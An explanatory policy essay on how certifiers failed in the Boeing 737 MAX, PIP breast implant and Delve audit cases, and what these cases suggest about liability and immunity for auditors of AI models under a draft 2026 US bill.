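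By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of its 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. A MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

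Software called MCAS played a central part in both crashes. The MAX's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, and MCAS compensated by pushing the nose down automatically. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the plane and the oncoming air. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept forcing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. On the Lion Air flight, it pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

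MCAS had become much stronger during development. The original design worked only at high speeds and could move the stabilizer, a horizontal surface on the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the plane handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a version that also worked at low speeds and could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees.

Boeing had already built a safer version for an Air Force tanker. That version took readings from at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and let the pilot override it by pulling back on the stick.

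### What the FAA's reviewers did not know

Boeing told the FAA about MCAS but presented it as an addition to an older system called Speed Trim because, according to notes from a 2013 meeting, calling it a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. An authorized representative agreed to this description of MCAS. Boeing later told the committee that its team had decided to keep the name MCAS, but the notes show that Boeing meant to use the name only internally.

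On the day managers approved the stronger version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked an FAA official for permission to leave the system out of the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign, and the committee could not determine whether Forkner knew about it. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022.

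In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the outcome "catastrophic". The typical reaction time in Boeing's records was about four seconds, the same as federal guidance assumes. No rule required Boeing to report the slower result, and the committee found no evidence that any of the four authorized representatives who knew about it told the FAA.

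One representative asked in December 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could cause MCAS to act wrongly. Six months later, an adviser to the representatives asked a similar question. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately if the readings were faulty, but it didn't shut down in either crash.

Boeing says it told regulators many times that MCAS now worked at lower speeds, and that FAA staff watched the stronger version during flight tests. The committee quotes a panel of international aviation authorities, which found that the information had reached separate groups within the FAA in fragments. Boeing had also not updated some certification documents to describe the change.

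Delegation is only part of the explanation. The FAA kept the right to approve the two main safety analyses covering MCAS until the last few months of the project. It delegated approval of the first to Boeing in December 2016 and approval of the second in January 2017, after rejecting a draft that needed corrections. FAA engineers therefore had the chance to question both documents. The international panel believed that if the engineers had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a special study of it, which would probably have revealed the danger.

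The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in February 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA had not completely understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that Boeing's certification unit was not structured to ensure that its staff were independent enough. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the House committee obtained, 39% of the authorized representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure.

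Two crashes of a plane that met the rules prove that the system could approve a very dangerous plane. The committee argued that they also proved the system was "fundamentally flawed". But the inspector general described the FAA's historical safety record as excellent, so the crashes are weak evidence about how often delegation fails.

### Boeing's authority after the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Senator Maria Cantwell explained one of its main limits on delegation in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). The FAA must verify a manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave, such as the four-second reaction time, before delegating work on safety-critical design features.

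Boeing kept its certification unit, but the FAA took away some of the unit's powers. It stopped the unit from issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each finished plane is safe to operate, for new MAX planes in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In 2022 the FAA also renewed the unit's overall authority for three years instead of the usual five, and said it would check whether Boeing had dealt with problems such as interference with the unit's work.

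Cantwell's letter also describes how the FAA came close to prematurely restoring Boeing's power to issue certificates. In August 2023, FAA officials asked their superiors to restore it, citing steady improvement in Boeing's production. The inspector general later found that the FAA's own data showed quality getting worse. In January 2024, before senior officials had decided, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the FAA then limited MAX production to 38 planes a month, and had raised the limit to 47 by the summer of 2026.

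In May 2025, the FAA renewed the unit's authority for another three years. From the end of September, Boeing and the agency issued certificates for some planes in alternating weeks (FAA (2025)). The FAA found similar production quality in both sets of weeks and returned full authority to issue the certificates to Boeing on July 20, 2026 (FAA (2026)).

Having Boeing and the FAA alternate weeks was a sensible test, because they checked similar planes from the same factories, and it was a better basis for the decision than the officials' impressions in 2023. But Boeing knew the FAA was comparing their findings, so its staff may have been unusually careful. The announcement also gives no figures. And the test covered only how well Boeing built each plane, so it could not have caught a design flaw like the dangerous version of MCAS, which even a perfectly built MAX would have had.

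The FAA has been more cautious about designs. When it certified the smaller MAX-7 in August 2026, it said it had carried out or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, pilots' reactions and other critical subjects (FAA (2026)). The inspector general still lists two of the 14 recommendations from 2021 as open. One is for the FAA to update its rule on adding new technology to old designs, as happened with MCAS on the 737.

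### The wrong silicone in PIP's breast implants

Boeing's certifiers worked for Boeing, while the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had an outside certifier. European law required breast implant makers to hire an approved private examiner, called a notified body, and in 1997 PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company.

TÜV Rheinland's main task was to assess PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing and making implants. It also reviewed the design documents, which specified a medical-grade silicone gel. But from 2001 PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone.

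TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or had an implant tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had ordered his staff to hide the unapproved gel from the inspectors. With several days' notice, the staff could remove the gel's containers and paperwork before the inspectors arrived.

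French regulators discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptured implants. By then, about 300,000 or more women worldwide had received PIP implants. A British review later found that PIP implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence of a serious long-term health risk. A French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud.

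An unannounced visit might have caught PIP, but staff could still have kept the unapproved gel in a building the inspectors didn't enter. Two other checks would have been harder to evade. An inspector could have compared the amount of approved gel PIP bought with the number of implants it sold, or bought an implant from a hospital supplier and had a laboratory analyze its gel.

The AI care assistant's developer could commit a similar fraud by having a large, accurate model certified and then selling a smaller one that costs less to run. A certifier could check for this by comparing the developer's computing bills with the expected cost of running the certified model.

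### Whether the women could sue the certifier

PIP collapsed in 2010, so patients had little chance of collecting damages from it. A German woman sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, and Germany's highest civil court asked the EU Court of Justice what a notified body has to do.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if they had evidence that a device might break the rules, they had to take every step necessary to meet their obligations. The court also said that these examinations exist to protect patients, but left each country to decide when patients could claim damages from a careless notified body.

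The German court rejected the woman's claim later that year. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the court accepted that notified bodies could in principle be liable to patients and sent the case back to a lower court.

French courts were more favorable to patients but changed course several times. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, and France's highest court overturned the reversal in 2018. In May 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent. In a separate case in 2017, the Toulon court ordered it to pay an initial €3,000 to each of about 20,000 women. TÜV Rheinland argued throughout that it had done what the law required and that PIP had deceived it too.

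Both sides in the debate over certifiers' liability can cite this history. The lawsuits gave some patients a source of compensation when the manufacturer could not pay. But the courts took more than a decade to establish what the certifier should have done, so other certifiers learned little from them in the meantime.

The EU changed its rules sooner. In 2013 the European Commission recommended unannounced audits, and a 2017 regulation required them at least once every five years, with tests of product samples. Fraud could still cause a lot of harm between audits.

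### Disputed security reports from Delve

A certifier can also fail by approving a client without examining it. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a startup that helps companies pass security audits, of arranging such approvals on a large scale.

Customers of the startup Delve wanted documents to reassure buyers, such as an ISO 27001 certificate for managing information security or a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses a company's controls. DeepDelver (2026) alleges in *Delve* that the startup faked evidence and wrote conclusions for audit firms that approved them without proper checks. Captain Compliance, another compliance vendor, says in *The Delve Scandal* that a leaked spreadsheet linked to hundreds of confidential draft reports, and that an analysis of 494 SOC 2 reports found conclusions written in advance.

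Delve publicly disputes the claims and says the reports resemble each other because they use standard industry templates, according to Inc. The accusations are detailed, but it has not been established whether Delve or the auditors fabricated anything. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) treated the claims as unproven at the end of March, and none of these accounts identifies a customer whose data was stolen because of a false report.

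Delve's explanation could account for identical descriptions of how an auditor works, but not easily for identical test results at companies with different systems, or for final conclusions dated before the auditor had received any evidence. Even a completed draft is ambiguous, because an auditor might start with standard wording such as "no exceptions found" and correct it later. Comparing the auditors' working papers with the customers' systems would be the best way to settle the matter.

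IANS also warns that companies that relied on the reports could face legal claims themselves if the reports were unreliable. An AI law that gave certified companies legal protection would have to specify whether an honest developer keeps it when the certifier never did the work. If the developer kept its protection, injured people would bear the losses from the certifier's fraud. Removing the protection would give developers a reason to choose certifiers carefully rather than pick the fastest and cheapest one.

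### What happened to the certifiers

The consequences for the examiners varied widely and did not closely follow the amount of harm.

| Examiner | Effect on its approval | Claims by injured people |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | Kept its role, with new limits on delegation | US law generally protects it |
| Boeing's certification unit | Lost some powers in 2019 and 2022, regained them by July 2026 | Boeing had to answer for the crashes as the manufacturer |
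| TÜV Rheinland | Remained an approved examiner of medical devices | Liable in France, mixed results in Germany |
| Xtra Aerospace | Lost its FAA certificate in October 2019 | Not comparable, because it repaired a part |

Xtra Aerospace, a Florida repair shop, had rebuilt the faulty sensor on the Lion Air plane. The House committee reports that the FAA revoked the shop's certificate because it had failed to keep proper records and to show that it had suitable equipment and trained staff. Although Xtra repaired parts and didn't certify products, its case shows that the FAA was willing to withdraw an approval completely. Closing one repair shop caused little disruption, but if the FAA had abolished Boeing's unit, it wouldn't have had enough engineers to take over the unit's work.

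An AI regulator could face the same problem. If it licenses only three IVOs and one of them examines half the market, revoking that IVO's license could leave dozens of developers without an examiner. The threat of revocation is more credible when other IVOs have the capacity to take on those developers.

In Delve's case, the firms that signed the reports are the ones that could lose an approval. Captain Compliance reports that Delve left Y Combinator, the startup investor that backed it. Its departure would be a commercial penalty and wouldn't prove the allegations.

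### Should injured people be able to sue an AI certifier?

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which would make large AI developers hire IVOs, would give a licensed IVO immunity from all claims arising from a catastrophe caused by a model it had audited. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, through events such as a cyberattack or the release of a biological weapon. If the care assistant caused one patient's overdose, that would not count, so the patient could still try to sue the assistant's certifier.

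American courts have sometimes allowed claims against certifiers. In 1969 a California court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* magazine, which had given the shoes its seal of approval.

The only exception to the draft's immunity is for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. The victim would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed its legal obligations and the regulator's guidance could not be guilty of it. The exception does not cover property damage. If an IVO knowingly approved a dangerous model that then caused a $2 billion cyberattack without injuring anyone, the affected businesses could not sue it.

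Even people covered by the exception would struggle to use it, because they would have to describe the misconduct in detail at the start of the case, before the court let them demand the IVO's documents. The draft also exempts audit reports from freedom of information requests. Most victims would therefore need a whistleblower or a government investigation to learn what the IVO did wrong.

There are good reasons to give IVOs some protection. An audit might earn a firm $2 million, while a single catastrophe could bring claims of more than $1 billion. Few firms could pay that or find insurance for it, so careful auditors might refuse the work, and developers would be unable to get the audits that the law required. Large suppliers withdrew from the medical implant market, which shows that this fear is realistic. An auditor worried about lawsuits might also write vague reports, although the regulator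 needs to know exactly what could go wrong.

The draft does not offer developers similar immunity, so victims could still sue them. Public certifiers are protected too. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that passengers and airlines could not sue the FAA over how it had certified planes. But unlike the FAA, which doesn't depend on winning Boeing's business, an IVO may lose a client by being strict.

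The main argument against immunity is that conflict of interest. A supplier of implant materials sells a physical product and may know little about its final use, but an IVO sells only its judgment about safety. If it can't be sued for carelessness, it has less reason to spend money on a thorough audit. Victims may also need to sue the certifier because the manufacturer can't pay, as happened when PIP collapsed. A large AI developer is less likely to go bankrupt after an ordinary accident, but a catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns.

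A simple calculation suggests that when disasters are rare, the threat of losing its license would be too weak on its own to keep an IVO careful. Supporters of immunity can point to this threat because the draft requires the regulator to revoke a license if, for example, the IVO loses its independence or the models it verified turn out not to be safe enough.

Suppose a thorough audit costs an IVO $1 million more than a superficial one and reduces the chance of a $1 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The extra work is worth $5 million to society. But if the IVO would lose a $20 million license after any disaster, the thorough audit saves it only $100,000 on average, so it would do the superficial one.

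If victims could also sue the IVO for negligence, up to a total of $100 million, a superficial auditor would expect to pay $1 million and a thorough one nothing, assuming that courts can tell them apart. Together with the lower risk of losing its license, this gives the IVO a reason to do the thorough audit. The cap is only a tenth of the possible loss, which makes insurance more realistic. But as with insurance for developers, the incentive would remain only if insurers could tell careful auditors from careless ones.

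A regulator could also catch careless IVOs before a disaster. The draft lets it order another audit to reproduce or validate an earlier one, much like the back-checks on pollution auditors in Gujarat, but doesn't require it to do this regularly. The private audits matter a great deal because the proposal gives no federal agency a veto over a model's release, as Zweifel-Keegan points out in *A view from DC*. Congress could require repeat audits of a random sample and deny immunity to any IVO that missed a danger that a competent second auditor found.
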